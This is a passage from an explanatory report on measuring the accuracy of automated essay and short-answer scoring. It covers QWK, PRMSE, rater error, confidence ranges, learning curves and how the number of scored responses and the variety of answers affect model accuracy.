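| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Model with one rater's level of error | 0.805 | 0.577 |
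| Perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |

On ELLIPSE, BERT agrees with raters more than they agree with each other, but it still makes more error than a single rater would. A model can therefore exceed human-human agreement and still score less accurately than a typical rater. The figures also imply that there was probably more room for improvement in Mayfield and Black's comparison of BERT with word counts than the human-human agreement of 0.78 seemed to leave.

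Uto's limits assume that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters share a bias, such as favoring long essays, averaging their scores doesn't remove it. The formulas then overestimate the agreement a perfect model could reach, and a model could reach high agreement by learning the bias.

### Consistency, agreement and the true score

A fine-tuned model whose weights no longer change gives the same response the same score every time, while a rater may score a response differently on a second reading. Supporters of automated scoring often cite this consistency, but it does not make the scores accurate, since a program that gives every response a 0 is also perfectly consistent.

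Consistency, agreement and correctness can differ, as with the student who wrote only "condensation". Suppose 100 well-trained raters scored that answer, and 60 gave it a 0 and 40 gave it a 1, for an average of 0.4. Test theorists call the average over an unlimited number of such raters the true score. A model that always gives this answer a 0 is consistent, and its score is as close to the true score as a whole number can be. But if the one rater who scored it for the test set gave it a 1, the model's 0 counts as an error.

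Rater errors in the test scores lower the measured agreement of any model, even a perfect one. Uto simulated 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 10 by two raters who made random errors. When the errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the two raters' quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with each other was 0.48, and a model that gave every response its true score reached only 0.80 against the raters' average.

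*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) shows how much rater inconsistency can distort comparisons of scoring systems. The study simulated true scores for 10,000 responses, 200 raters of varying quality and 25 scoring systems. The same machine scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two inconsistent raters and at 0.86 with the average of two consistent ones. Subtracting human-human agreement from machine-human agreement didn't solve the problem, because the same machine came out about 0.05 better than the raters when they were consistent and about 0.30 better when they weren't. When the systems were ranked by this difference, some nearly perfect ones came out below mediocre ones.

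### Correcting for rater error with PRMSE

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) estimates how close the machine's scores are to the true scores, which nobody can observe directly. It requires a second, independent rating for at least some test responses, because the disagreement between two raters shows how much error a single rating contains.

In a hypothetical example, a second rater scores the same 100 responses as in the first table, with the same overall spread of scores. The two raters give 74 responses the same score and differ by one point on the other 26.

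1. The average squared difference between the raters is 26 / 100 = 0.26. Both raters' errors contribute to it, so the error variance of one rater is half of it, 0.13.
2. The average squared difference between the machine and the first rater is (23 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 100 = 0.35. Removing the rater's error leaves 0.35 − 0.13 = 0.22, the machine's estimated error against the true scores.
3. The variance of the first rater's scores is 0.61. Removing the rater's error leaves 0.48, the variance of the true scores. This is also the error someone would make by giving every response the average score.
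4. PRMSE = 1 − 0.22 / 0.48 = 0.54.

The machine's scores remove 54 percent of the error left by giving every response the average score. A single rater would remove 1 − 0.13 / 0.48 = 73 percent. The machine and the second rater each matched the first rater on 74 responses, but the machine removes less error because three of its misses were by two points, while all of the second rater's were by one.

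The same machine gets a higher PRMSE when the raters are less reliable. If the two raters had differed by one point on 40 responses instead of 26, a rater's error variance would be 0.20 and PRMSE would be 0.63, but the machine's QWK would still be 0.71. In simulations by Loukina and colleagues, one system's PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 whichever raters they used, close to the correct value of 0.80. The uncorrected version ranged from 0.43 to 0.71.

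ETS suggests a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, and more than 0.95 if machine and human scores are to be used interchangeably. The machine in the example meets all three of the 2012 rules: its QWK is 0.71, its SMD is 0.04, and its QWK is only 0.08 below the two raters' QWK of 0.79. But its PRMSE is well below 0.70. Casabianca and colleagues calculate PRMSE from unrounded machine scores, which would probably raise the figure somewhat.

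Casabianca and colleagues also mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. The QWK and PRMSE can't come from the same set of scores, because a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE above 0.4. They probably come from different samples or different versions of the machine's scores. This discrepancy is a good reason to ask which responses each published figure covers.

PRMSE is negative when a model's scores are further from the true scores than the average score would be. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, which reports both PRMSE and QWK, cites a value of −0.62 for language models that graded short answers without any scored examples.

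The correction works only if raters' errors are random, with no shared tendency to score too high or too low, and the double-scored responses are a large enough random sample. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores have a correlation above 0.65. With only 100 double-scored responses and inconsistent raters, some of their estimates came out near 1.6, although the true PRMSE can't exceed 1. The number of double-scored responses matters far more than the percentage. A state that sends 10 percent of responses to a second rater gets 5,000 double-scored responses if 50,000 students answer the item, but only 200, which is too few, if 2,000 do.

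### What a given PRMSE means for students

Thresholds would be easier to defend with evidence of what happens to students when agreement falls below them. Casabianca and colleagues looked for such evidence on an English proficiency test for schoolchildren, using the reading and writing scores of 11,532 test takers. They took one writing item that the machine scored almost perfectly (PRMSE 0.986), made the machine's scores worse in controlled ways, and counted how many students kept the performance level, out of four, that they had with a human score on the item.

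| Machine scores on the one item | PRMSE | QWK | Same level, 32-item test | Same level, 16-item test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.986 | 0.896 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Spread out too widely | 0.678 | 0.851 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Much too generous | 0.661 | 0.783 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Random error added | 0.464 | 0.565 | 96.8% | 90.0% |

Two of the altered versions have nearly the same PRMSE and both passed the 0.70 rule for QWK, but on the short test one changed the levels of 1.3 percent of students and the other 7.8 percent. The effect of machine error therefore depends on its type and on how much the item counts. The experiment covered a single item, and most of the score came from multiple-choice questions, so it can't show what would happen if a machine scored every item.

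ETS adjusts its threshold to the test, based on how much the case for the scores depends on their agreement with raters, how the machine's score enters the final result, and how much harm an error could do. For a high-stakes writing test with two essays, each scored as the average of a machine's score and a rater's, ETS suggests a PRMSE of 0.75. For a low-stakes test with many items that a machine scores alone, ETS set a threshold of 0.80 for a related measure, the squared correlation with the true score. It suggested 0.90 or even 0.95 if such a test had fewer items and high stakes. ETS also found that models trained on ratings with a human-human QWK below 0.60 are nearly always too inaccurate to use.

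State programmes apply their own rules. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that every item its engine scored that spring met all the state's performance criteria.

### How uncertain the figures are

A test set is a sample, so another set of responses to the same item would give a different kappa. A common approximation for the standard error of kappa is

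SE = √(pₒ(1 − pₑ′) / n) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ′ = pₒ,

where n is the number of test responses. For the first table this is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) / 0.626 = 0.07, and a 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way. A longer formula gives the range for QWK. The next table shows both for the same pattern of agreement at different test-set sizes.

| Test responses | Range for a kappa of 0.58 | Range for a QWK of 0.71 |
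|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 to 0.63 | 0.67 to 0.75 |

If a model's measured QWK is 0.71 on 100 test responses, its true QWK could plausibly be well below the 0.70 threshold or well above it. Even 1,000 responses are not enough to tell which side it is on. Halving the range of plausible values takes four times as many responses, and human raters must score all of them. The ranges also leave out variation from retraining the model with a different random seed.

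Most ASAP short-answer items have about 500 test responses, so a QWK difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods on one item means little. Averages over ten items are steadier. Albatarni and Elsayed found in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK can be unstable or misleading when data sets are small, score distributions are uneven or score ranges differ.

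### Condor's physics answers

*Exploring Automatic Short Answer Grading as a Tool* (Condor, 2020) shows why it helps to check reported figures against each other. This early test of BERT with few scored responses per item used answers that 40 college students had typed to a tutoring program on Newtonian physics. Experts had rated each answer as correct, correct but incomplete, contradictory or incorrect.

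Condor dropped every item with fewer than 20 answers, leaving 994 answers to 28 items, with 20 to 69 answers each. Condor then merged the four ratings into two, "correct" and everything else, and trained one pooled BERT model on all the items. The model's input was the item's background text, the item and the student's answer. Condor randomly assigned 70 percent of the answers to training, 15 percent to validation and 15 percent, about 149 answers, to the test set. The best model, trained for eight epochs, had a reported accuracy of 0.760 and a kappa of 0.684.

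Those two numbers can't describe the same table. An accuracy of 0.760 means that the model and the experts disagreed on 24 percent of answers. With two categories, chance agreement is lowest when all the disagreements go in one direction and the rest of the answers are evenly split. On 150 answers, that would look like this:

| | Model: correct | Model: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: correct | 57 | 36 |
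| Expert: incorrect | 0 | 57 |

Chance agreement is then (1 − 0.24²) / 2 = 0.471, and kappa is (0.760 − 0.471) / (1 − 0.471) = 0.546. Every other arrangement with the same accuracy gives a lower kappa. A kappa of 0.684 requires an accuracy of at least 0.838. The paper doesn't include the table of agreements and disagreements, so readers can't tell which figure is wrong or whether the two come from different runs.

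If the accuracy is right, kappa was probably close to 0.5, and with about 149 test answers its 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly ±0.14. There were only about five test answers per item, too few to show whether the model worked on any particular item. Answers from the same 40 students could appear in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't show how well the model would score answers from new students.

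Condor concluded that fewer than 70 answers per item were enough for BERT to assist a human rater, for instance by flagging scores that deserve a second look. Condor did not propose letting the model score high-stakes tests alone. The training set had about 25 answers per item on average, but the model was trained on all of them together, about 700 answers to related items on one topic. An item-specific model trained on 25 answers would have far less data.

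## How accuracy changes with the number of scored responses per item

Most testing programmes train a separate model for each item instead of a pooled one like Condor's, so they need to know how accurate an item's model becomes with 50, 500 or 5,000 scored responses. Researchers study this with a learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the number of scored responses in its training set.

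### How researchers make a learning curve

Suppose raters have scored 2,000 responses to the condensation item. A researcher could then proceed as follows.

1. Set aside 500 responses as a test set, which stays the same throughout.
2. Draw 100 responses at random from the other 1,500, train a model on them and measure its QWK on the test set.
3. Repeat step 2 with 19 more random samples of 100, and average the 20 results.
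4. Do the same with samples of 200, 400 and 800.

The test set has to stay the same at every training size because QWK depends on the mix of responses in it, and part of any rise in QWK could otherwise come from an easier test. Repeated sampling matters because one sample of 100 may contain ten versions of a common misconception and another none. A testing programme will train its final model on one sample and can't know whether it is a lucky one, so the spread of the 20 results is as useful as their average.

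The spread is harder to interpret when the samples include most of the available responses. Two random samples of 100 out of 1,500 share about seven responses, but two samples of 1,200 share about 960. Models trained on mostly the same responses tend to perform similarly, even if a new set of 1,200 would have given a different result.

### Fewer than 100 scored responses

In a 2023 follow-up to their comparison of BERT with the similarity method, Bexte and colleagues measured learning curves for the ten ASAP short-answer items. They trained on 5 to 50 answers per item in steps of five, with 20 random samples at each size. BERT and the similarity method used four scored answers per item for validation, and the word-count model trained on all its scored answers.

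BERT did badly on random samples of this size. The similarity method was ahead in most cases. Trained methods generally beat baselines that copy the score of the most similar scored answer, but BERT on random samples did not. Part of the reason is probably again the small number of updates, which was at most 140 with 50 answers, compared with 2,500 with 1,000. Four validation answers are also a poor basis for choosing the best of 20 epochs.

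Balanced samples, which contain the same number of answers at each score, raised QWK by an average of 0.09 over random samples of the same size. A random sample of ten answers may include no full-credit answer for the model to learn from. But raters have to score responses before anyone can pick a balanced sample. If 5 percent of responses earn full credit, raters have to read about 200 to find ten. Bexte and colleagues mention that in classrooms a teacher could write example answers for each score, which would take less work, but their experiment used only real student answers.

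BERT's results also depended more on the choice of sample than the similarity method's did. For balanced samples, the spread in the similarity method's results shrank as the samples grew, but the spread in BERT's did not. On the Student Response Analysis corpus, the similarity method led on SciEntsBank, and the word-count model led on Beetle. The large lead for word counts at 60 answers per item in their earlier paper therefore doesn't establish a general rule for which method to use when data are scarce.

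Choi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the eight ASAP essay items. Each model combines the output of a BERT model that processes the whole essay with that of a smaller BERT model that processes each sentence. The QWK, averaged over the overall score and trait scores such as organisation and word choice, was 0.494 with 16 training essays, 0.599 with 32, 0.675 with 128 and 0.720 with about 1,000. The QWK with 32 essays was therefore 83 percent of the QWK with about 1,000.

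These figures understate how many essays must be scored to use a small training set. For training sets of up to 128 essays, Choi and colleagues drew samples with a balanced spread of scores and used an equal number of essays for validation. The result for 32 training essays therefore needed 64 scored essays, and a programme would have to score more than that to find 64 with balanced scores.

The eight items also improved by very different amounts. Item 6 had the second-lowest QWK with 32 essays (0.578) and the highest with the full data (0.763). Over the same range, QWK rose by 0.169 for item 3 and by only 0.084 for item 2. A developer who ranked the items by their QWK with 32 essays would have misjudged which ones were suitable for automated scoring.

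*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026) is mainly about computer-generated training essays, but its comparison models, plain BERT trained on real essays, provide a learning curve for each of three collections of writing by English learners. The collections are scripts from the Cambridge First Certificate exam (FCE), scored from 0 to 20; texts from the Write & Improve practice website, rated on a scale from beginner to near-native; and the ELLIPSE essays. Each collection had the same test set at every training size, and the three smaller sizes used five samples each.

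| Training essays | FCE | Write & Improve | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.309 | 0.395 | 0.519 |
| 100 | 0.386 | 0.634 | 0.586 |
| 200 | 0.456 | 0.755 | 0.627 |
| 1,725 (FCE), 3,480 (W&I), 2,000 (ELLIPSE) | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.701 |

All of these models were trained on essays pooled across items. Each collection covers about 30 to 50 items, so even the largest training sets had only 56 to 70 essays per item. The results therefore can't show how many responses a single item needs, but they do show the shape of BERT's learning curve. On Write & Improve, the standard deviation of QWK across the five samples was 0.115 with 50 training essays, 0.042 with 100 and 0.026 with 200. With 50 essays, a QWK anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.51 would not be surprising.

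Some of the improvement from extra training essays came from matching the raters' score scale more closely. On ELLIPSE, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the raters' rose only from 0.65 with 50 essays to 0.73 with 2,000, while QWK rose from 0.52 to 0.70. The model trained on 50 essays ranked essays fairly well but often gave them the wrong score. On the FCE scripts, however, rank correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.68, so the model was still learning to rank the essays.

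### From 100 to 1,600 scored responses

Bexte and colleagues extended their curves for the ASAP short answers to 1,000 responses per item, this time using only random samples. Soon after 100 responses, the neural methods were clearly ahead of word counts. The similarity method overtook word counts with far fewer responses than BERT needed, and BERT matched the similarity method only from about 750 responses onwards. A programme that expects to score 200 or 300 responses per item therefore has some reason to prefer the similarity method, at least for short answers like these.

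The largest set of item-level learning curves predates BERT. Heilman and Madnani (2015), in *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance*, used 44 short-answer items in science, mathematics, reading and other subjects, with responses averaging 9 to 111 words. For each item, they trained a model on 20 random samples of 100 responses, then 200, 400 and so on, up to the item's full training set. The model's features were single words, word pairs and the rough length of the response.

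| Training responses | Mean QWK | Standard deviation across items | Lowest item | Highest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.782 |
| 200 | 0.649 | 0.085 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| 400 | 0.688 | 0.085 | 0.473 | 0.828 |
| 800 | 0.730 | 0.079 | 0.540 | 0.851 |
| 1,600 | 0.747 | 0.074 | 0.590 | 0.863 |

The best item had a higher QWK with 100 responses (0.782) than the average item had with 1,600 (0.747). The worst item's QWK was still 0.590 or below with 1,600 responses.

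Some items have no results at the larger sample sizes, because training sets ranged from 359 to 2,633 responses. Heilman and Madnani analysed 224 results, counting each item at each sample size and once more with its full training set. If all 44 items had results at all five sizes, there would be 264, so 40 are missing, all at 400 responses or above. The average at 1,600 therefore covers fewer items than the average at 100. Part of the difference between two rows may come from this change of items, which matters for a rise as small as the 0.017 from 800 to 1,600.

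Heilman and Madnani also correlated QWK with features of the training data. The correlation was 0.55 with the logarithm of the number of training responses, so training size accounts for about 30 percent of the variance in QWK across items and sizes. It was 0.39 with the logarithm of the number of examples of the rarest score. It was −0.37 with response length, so items with longer answers tended to have lower QWK. The number of possible scores was almost uncorrelated with QWK (0.03).

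A 2022 experiment on six Japanese reading items shows how much the kind of human scoring can change the accuracy curve. The items came from mock exams for high school students, and each had 2,100 answers. Raters scored each answer on three or four criteria and marked the words that earned points for each. On the condensation item, a rater would mark "water in the air" for one point and "cools down and turns into drops" for the other. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to find these phrases in new answers, then trained a separate classifier to turn BERT's vectors for the phrases into points.

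| Training answers per item | No phrases | Phrases found by BERT | Phrases marked by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.590 | 0.820 | 0.934 |
| 200 | 0.659 | 0.857 | 0.950 |
| 400 | 0.706 | 0.877 | 0.959 |
| 800 | 0.737 | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| 1,600 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.969 |

Agreement between human scorers on these items averaged 0.873, so the model that found its own phrases reached that level with about 400 answers. An earlier recurrent network, which reads text word by word, had needed about 800.

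For the "no phrases" column, the researchers used BERT's vectors without fine-tuning them to predict the score, so ordinary fine-tuned BERT would probably have been more accurate. The column on the right is nearly flat, which suggests that the model needed most of the training data to find the relevant words and very little to score them. This is partly a result of the design, though, because the model gave zero points for any criterion without a marked phrase. Raters also take longer to mark phrases in 400 answers than to give 400 scores.

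The experiment's one departure from the usual procedure was to test at each size on all the answers not used for training, so the test set shrank from 2,000 answers to 500 as the training set grew. At 1,600 training answers, any two of the five training sets must also have shared at least 1,100 answers. The results in the last row are therefore less certain than the others.

### From 500 to 15,000 scored essays

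Ormerod, Jafari and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines*, tested much larger training sets. They had 15,000 single-scored responses to each of two essay items, and trained separate models for three traits: organisation, elaboration and conventions (spelling and grammar). The training data grew from 500 to 15,000 responses in steps of 500, with a fixed validation set of another 2,000 responses per item. They split the data at each size five ways and averaged the results, so a model at the "500" mark probably trained on about 400 responses. They trained 2,700 models of three types: BERT, a recurrent network without pre-training, and an engine that combined 16 writing features with latent semantic analysis.

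The feature-based engine improved little after the first few hundred responses, and in some cases its QWK fell slightly as the data grew. The recurrent network was far behind on small samples, where some of its training runs failed, but with enough data it usually overtook the feature-based engine on elaboration and organisation. BERT did well at 500 responses and in most cases kept improving with more. On conventions, it was well ahead of both other engines at every sample size. Ormerod and colleagues suggest that BERT can detect errors because it was pre-trained on correctly written text, which essays full of mistakes don't resemble.

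More data did not noticeably improve SMD for any of the three types. The average score of even 400 responses is usually within about 0.05 standard deviations of the average for all responses, so more responses add little information about the average. If a model has an SMD of 0.20 at 500 responses, the cause is probably something other than too little data, such as rounding or raters who scored the training and test responses differently.

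Ormerod and colleagues trained every model with standard settings because tuning 2,700 models would have taken too long. They expected tuning to raise the neural models' results by 5 to 10 percent, so the curves show how each type of model responds to data better than they show the best QWK it can reach.

A sample of several hundred can also contain too few responses with the rarest scores. On one of the two items, 0.7 percent of responses in the validation set had the top score for elaboration. At that rate, a random sample of 500 would contain three or four such responses, and a sample of 15,000 about 105.

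### What each doubling adds

Most learning curves are easier to compare by the gain in QWK each time the training set doubles. If a study skips some training-set sizes, dividing the total gain by the number of doublings gives an average. In Choi and colleagues' study, for example, QWK rose from 0.675 with 128 essays to 0.720 with about 1,000, a gain of 0.045 over almost exactly three doublings, or 0.015 per doubling.

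| Data and model | Smallest size (QWK) | Largest size (QWK) | Gain from first doubling | Gain per doubling at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP essays, BERT-based model per item | 16 (0.494) | about 1,000 (0.720) | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| FCE scripts, pooled BERT | 50 (0.309) | 1,725 (0.585) | 0.077 | 0.041 |
| Write & Improve, pooled BERT | 50 (0.395) | 3,480 (0.833) | 0.239 | 0.019 |
| ELLIPSE, pooled BERT | 50 (0.519) | 2,000 (0.701) | 0.067 | 0.022 |
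| 44 short-answer items, word counts | 100 (0.600) | 1,600 (0.747) | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| Six Japanese items, phrases found by BERT | 100 (0.820) | 1,600 (0.906) | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| Six Japanese items, no phrases | 100 (0.590) | 1,600 (0.766) | 0.069 | 0.029 |

The QWKs in different rows aren't comparable, because the scales, raters and test sets differ, but the gains from doubling the number of scored responses are more similar. Below about 100 responses, doubling can add 0.1 or more to QWK. Between 100 and 400 responses, it typically adds 0.02 to 0.07 for item-specific models, and beyond 800 it adds 0.01 to 0.03.

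Each doubling of the scored responses costs twice as much as the one before. At 20 to 25 cents per one-minute reading, double-scoring 100 more responses costs $40 to $50, and double-scoring 800 more costs $320 to $400. For an item with half a million responses, $400 is a small price for another 0.02 of QWK. For an item with 2,000 responses, double-scoring 1,600 of them takes 3,200 readings, which is more than scoring all 2,000 once by hand.

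On a single item, gains this small are well within the uncertainty of a 500-response test set. Testing every model on the same responses makes the differences between their results more reliable than the results themselves, because an unusually hard test set lowers all the results together.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

A programme that has scored 400 responses may want to know what 1,600 would achieve before paying for them. A simple formula for diminishing returns is

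QWK(n) = a − b × n^(−c),

where n is the number of training responses, a is the plateau that the curve approaches, b sets how far below the plateau it starts, and c sets how fast it closes the gap. Under this formula, every doubling adds a fixed fraction of what the previous doubling added.

Heilman and Madnani's averages at 100, 200 and 400 responses are enough to work out all three numbers.

1. The gain from 100 to 200 is 0.049 and the gain from 200 to 400 is 0.039.
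2. Each gain is therefore 0.039 / 0.049 = 0.80 times the one before, which makes c about 0.33.
3. Adding up all the future gains, each 0.80 times the last, gives a further 0.152, so the plateau a is 0.688 + 0.152 = 0.84.
4. The curve has to pass through 0.600 at n = 100, which makes b about 1.09.

The formula then predicts a QWK of 0.719 at 800 responses and 0.744 at 1,600. The measured values were 0.730 and 0.747, so both predictions were within about 0.01.

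The plateau is much less reliable. If the formula were right, any three consecutive sample sizes in the same data would give roughly the same curve, but they don't.

| Sizes used to fit the curve | Plateau | Responses needed for 0.75 | Responses needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400 | 0.84 | about 2,000 | about 23,000 |
| 200, 400, 800 | none, because the gains grow | about 1,100 | about 2,300 |
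| 400, 800, 1,600 | 0.76 | about 2,000 | never |

The middle row is wrong, because the measured QWK was still 0.747 at 1,600 responses. In both other rows, the number of responses needed for a mean QWK of 0.75 is just past the end of the data. But for 0.80, one row gives 23,000 responses and the other implies that no number would be enough.

Small errors in the averages can cause this. If the mean at 400 responses had been 0.683 instead of 0.688, the first fit would have put the plateau at 0.76 instead of 0.84. A different set of random samples could easily change the mean by 0.005.

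The changing set of items in Heilman and Madnani's data might also contribute to this problem, but the Japanese experiment has the same problem even though it used the same six items at every size. When the formula is fitted to the first three sizes of the "no phrases" curve, it predicts a QWK of 0.738 and 0.760 for the last two, against measured values of 0.737 and 0.766. When it is fitted to the last three sizes, it gives a plateau of 1.19, which is impossible because QWK can't exceed 1. For the model that found its own phrases, the first three sizes give a plateau of 0.90, but the measured QWK at 1,600 answers was already above that, at 0.906.

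A developer can rule out some impossible curves by setting an upper limit on the plateau in advance. Uto's limit for a perfect model is about 0.94 when raters agree with each other at 0.79. That limit would exclude a plateau of 1.19 but not 0.76 or 0.84, so it doesn't settle which of those two to budget for.

In all three curves, fitting the formula to the results at 100, 200 and 400 responses predicted those at 800 and 1,600 to within about 0.012. However, these curves are averages over many items or repeated samples, and a curve for one item is much less smooth. It seems reasonable to use a fitted curve to decide whether to double the number of scored responses again, but not to estimate how many would eventually be enough.

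### Why no single number is enough

If QWKs across Heilman and Madnani's items are normally distributed, the means and standard deviations in their table imply that about 15 percent of items would reach a QWK of 0.70 with 100 scored responses, 44 percent with 400, 65 percent with 800 and 74 percent with 1,600. A programme that wants at least 0.70 on every item and scores 800 responses for each would therefore score more responses than some items need and still fall short on about a third of items. The percentages reaching 0.70 would probably be higher with fine-tuned BERT, but no published set of BERT learning curves covers as many items.

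The Japanese items differ just as much, although they come from the same kind of exam. For each item, the table shows the smallest training set at which the model that found its own phrases matched human-human agreement.

| Item | Human-human QWK | Training answers needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 800 |

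The average of about 400 answers describes only two of the six items.

Accuracy can differ even between closely related items with the same number of training responses. Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025), in *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, gave college students a DNA sequence with a mutation and asked how the mutation would affect replication, transcription and translation. The same 2,861 students answered all three items. After training on 1,430 responses per item, BERT gave the same label as the experts (correct, incomplete or incorrect) to 90.7 percent of test responses on replication, 91.2 percent on transcription and 82.8 percent on translation.

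The gap is wider when measured against a model that labels every response "correct". Such a model would have matched the experts on 66 percent of test responses for translation and 55 percent for both replication and transcription. BERT improved on it by about 35 points for replication and transcription but only 16 for translation.

More data seems unlikely to close the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also measured accuracy in steps of about 35 responses for models first trained on one or both of the other items, and the curves flattened well before they reached the full training set. They drew only one sample at each size, so the small rises and dips mean little.

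Heilman and Madnani tested whether a programme could predict an item's QWK without training a model for it. They fitted a regression to four features of the training data: its size, the number of examples of the rarest score, the average length of responses and the number of possible scores. They then used it to predict QWK for a data set that they hadn't used to fit it. The average error was 0.03 for one set of reading items and 0.06 to 0.08 for the other reading items, the ASAP items and the mathematics items. For the science items it was 0.14, which is large enough to confuse a model that passes comfortably with one that a programme shouldn't use.

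### Estimating the curve for a new item

Published curves don't transfer reliably, so a programme has to measure its own. It can do this in stages, without committing to a large training set at the start.

1. Have two raters score a random set of 500 to 1,000 responses, which gives both a test set and an estimate of human-human agreement. Set it aside until the end.
2. Score another 200 responses, chosen at random. Split them into five parts, train on samples of 40, 80 and 160 responses drawn from four parts, and test on the remaining part, so that each part serves once as the test. Repeat with different random samples and different seeds.
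3. Fit the formula for diminishing returns and predict the QWK at double the training size.
4. If the prediction justifies the cost, score more responses and repeat. If two further doublings seem unlikely to reach the required QWK, have people score the item.
5. Train the final model on all the scored responses apart from a validation set, and measure it once on the test set.

The five-way split in step 2 keeps the test set out of these decisions without requiring more scored responses. With 200 responses, though, each part has only 40, so the estimates will be rough. Averaging over many samples reduces the effect of which responses are chosen for training, but it can't make up for having so few to test on.

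The programme should look at the weakest results as well as the average. If 20 samples of 160 responses give an average QWK of 0.72 but four of them fall below 0.65, there is a real chance that the final model will too. Repeating the training on the same sample with different seeds shows how much of the spread comes from fine-tuning, which the programme can reduce by training several models. Reducing the spread that comes from the choice of responses usually requires more scored responses.

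It also helps to track SMD alongside QWK. If QWK is too low but still rising, buying more scored responses makes sense. If QWK is high enough but SMD stays at 0.20 as responses are added, as Ormerod and colleagues' results suggest it often will, the money is better spent on finding out why the model scores too high or too low.

A programme that introduces dozens of items a year could run the whole procedure on a few items of each type and use the resulting curves to set the starting training-set size for similar items. Each new item would still need its own test set, since accuracy differed by as much as eight percentage points even among three items about the same DNA mutation.

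## Why items with equal training data differ in accuracy

Two items can have the same number of scored responses from the same students and still produce models that differ greatly in accuracy. In *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses in 2016 ePIRLS*, Shin, Andersen and colleagues scored responses to 50 items on an international test of online reading, taken by 67,070 children in their fourth year of school in 15 countries and regions. Each student took two of the test's five tasks, so items within a country should have drawn roughly similar numbers of responses. Yet QWK ranged from 0.476 to 0.966 across items. It was at least 0.75 on 22 items and below 0.65 on 14.

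Shin and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each item, country and language on vectors from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, without fine-tuning the model itself. Fine-tuning would probably have raised many of their figures, but it can't remove differences between items that are caused by the responses or by the raters' scores.

### Variety in the answers

A model has to learn each way of answering an item from examples, so if students answer in many ways, a fixed number of scored responses contains fewer examples of each. Horbach and Zesch (2019), in *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*, distinguish variety in the ideas students express from variety in how they express the same idea.

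Variety in correct answers is usually manageable, but variety in wrong answers causes more trouble. "Name one state that borders Mexico", an item from a collection of US immigration test questions, has four right answers. When asked to name the economic system of the United States, many people wrote "democracy" or "US dollar", and many others made mistakes that hardly anyone else made. A model can learn that "democracy" earns no credit if that answer appears 30 times in the training set, but it learns little from a mistake that appears once.

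Students word the same idea differently. The reference answer to one electricity item defines voltage as the difference in electrical states between two terminals. One student wrote "electrial stat", and another wrote "measurement" instead of "difference". Pre-training helps BERT handle this variation, but it helps less with unusual misconceptions.

Shin and colleagues add a third kind of variety, which they take from a framework by Zesch, Horbach and Zehner (2023). It comes from responses that don't attempt the item in any normal way, such as random typing. According to the framework, a machine's agreement with raters depends mainly on variety, but feasibility also depends on ethics and computing power, either of which may prevent a programme from using an accurate model.

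To measure how varied the responses to an item were, Shin and colleagues drew 100 words at random from all of them, divided the number of different words by 100, and averaged this ratio over 5,000 draws. The median ratio was 0.47 for items that asked students to find a stated fact, and the medians were between 0.62 and 0.67 for items that asked for inference, interpretation or evaluation. Harder items also had more varied responses (a correlation of 0.53), and zero-credit responses were more varied than those that earned points.

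Accuracy tended to fall as variety rose, but the correlation was only −0.235, so the ratio used to measure variety accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in accuracy. One reason may be that the ratio counts "cold" and "chilled" as two words, although a pre-trained model treats them as similar. It therefore measures variety of wording better than variety of ideas, and variety of ideas is probably harder for the model.

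The number of points an item was worth affected accuracy much more than the variety ratio did. In a regression that included both, along with other item features, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower for two-point items than for one-point items, and 24 percentage points lower for three-point items. An increase of 0.10 in the ratio lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

Accuracy tends to be lower on items with more possible scores, partly because the model has more ways to be wrong, which the measure doesn't correct for. QWK does correct for chance, and Heilman and Madnani found almost no correlation between QWK and the number of possible scores. Fine distinctions can still be hard to learn. Horbach and Zesch cite the competition that produced the Student Response Analysis corpus, where systems scored the same responses with two, three or five labels. The best result, on a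 measure similar to accuracy, was 0.720 with two labels and 0.547 with five.

Answer length is easier to measure than variety, and a programme can check it before anyone has scored a response. Longer answers usually contain more ideas, in more possible orders. Horbach and Zesch trained word-based models on three collections, using 100 random samples at each training size. On average, items with answers of a few words had a higher QWK than ASAP items with answers of around 50 words.

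Horbach and Zesch picked four immigration items with answers of similar length, averaging 3.3 to 4.8 words, but the items' learning curves were far apart, especially at small training sizes. They suspect that differences in the balance of scores are the cause. If nearly everyone gives the same right answer, a small random sample may contain no wrong ones.

### Too few examples of some scores

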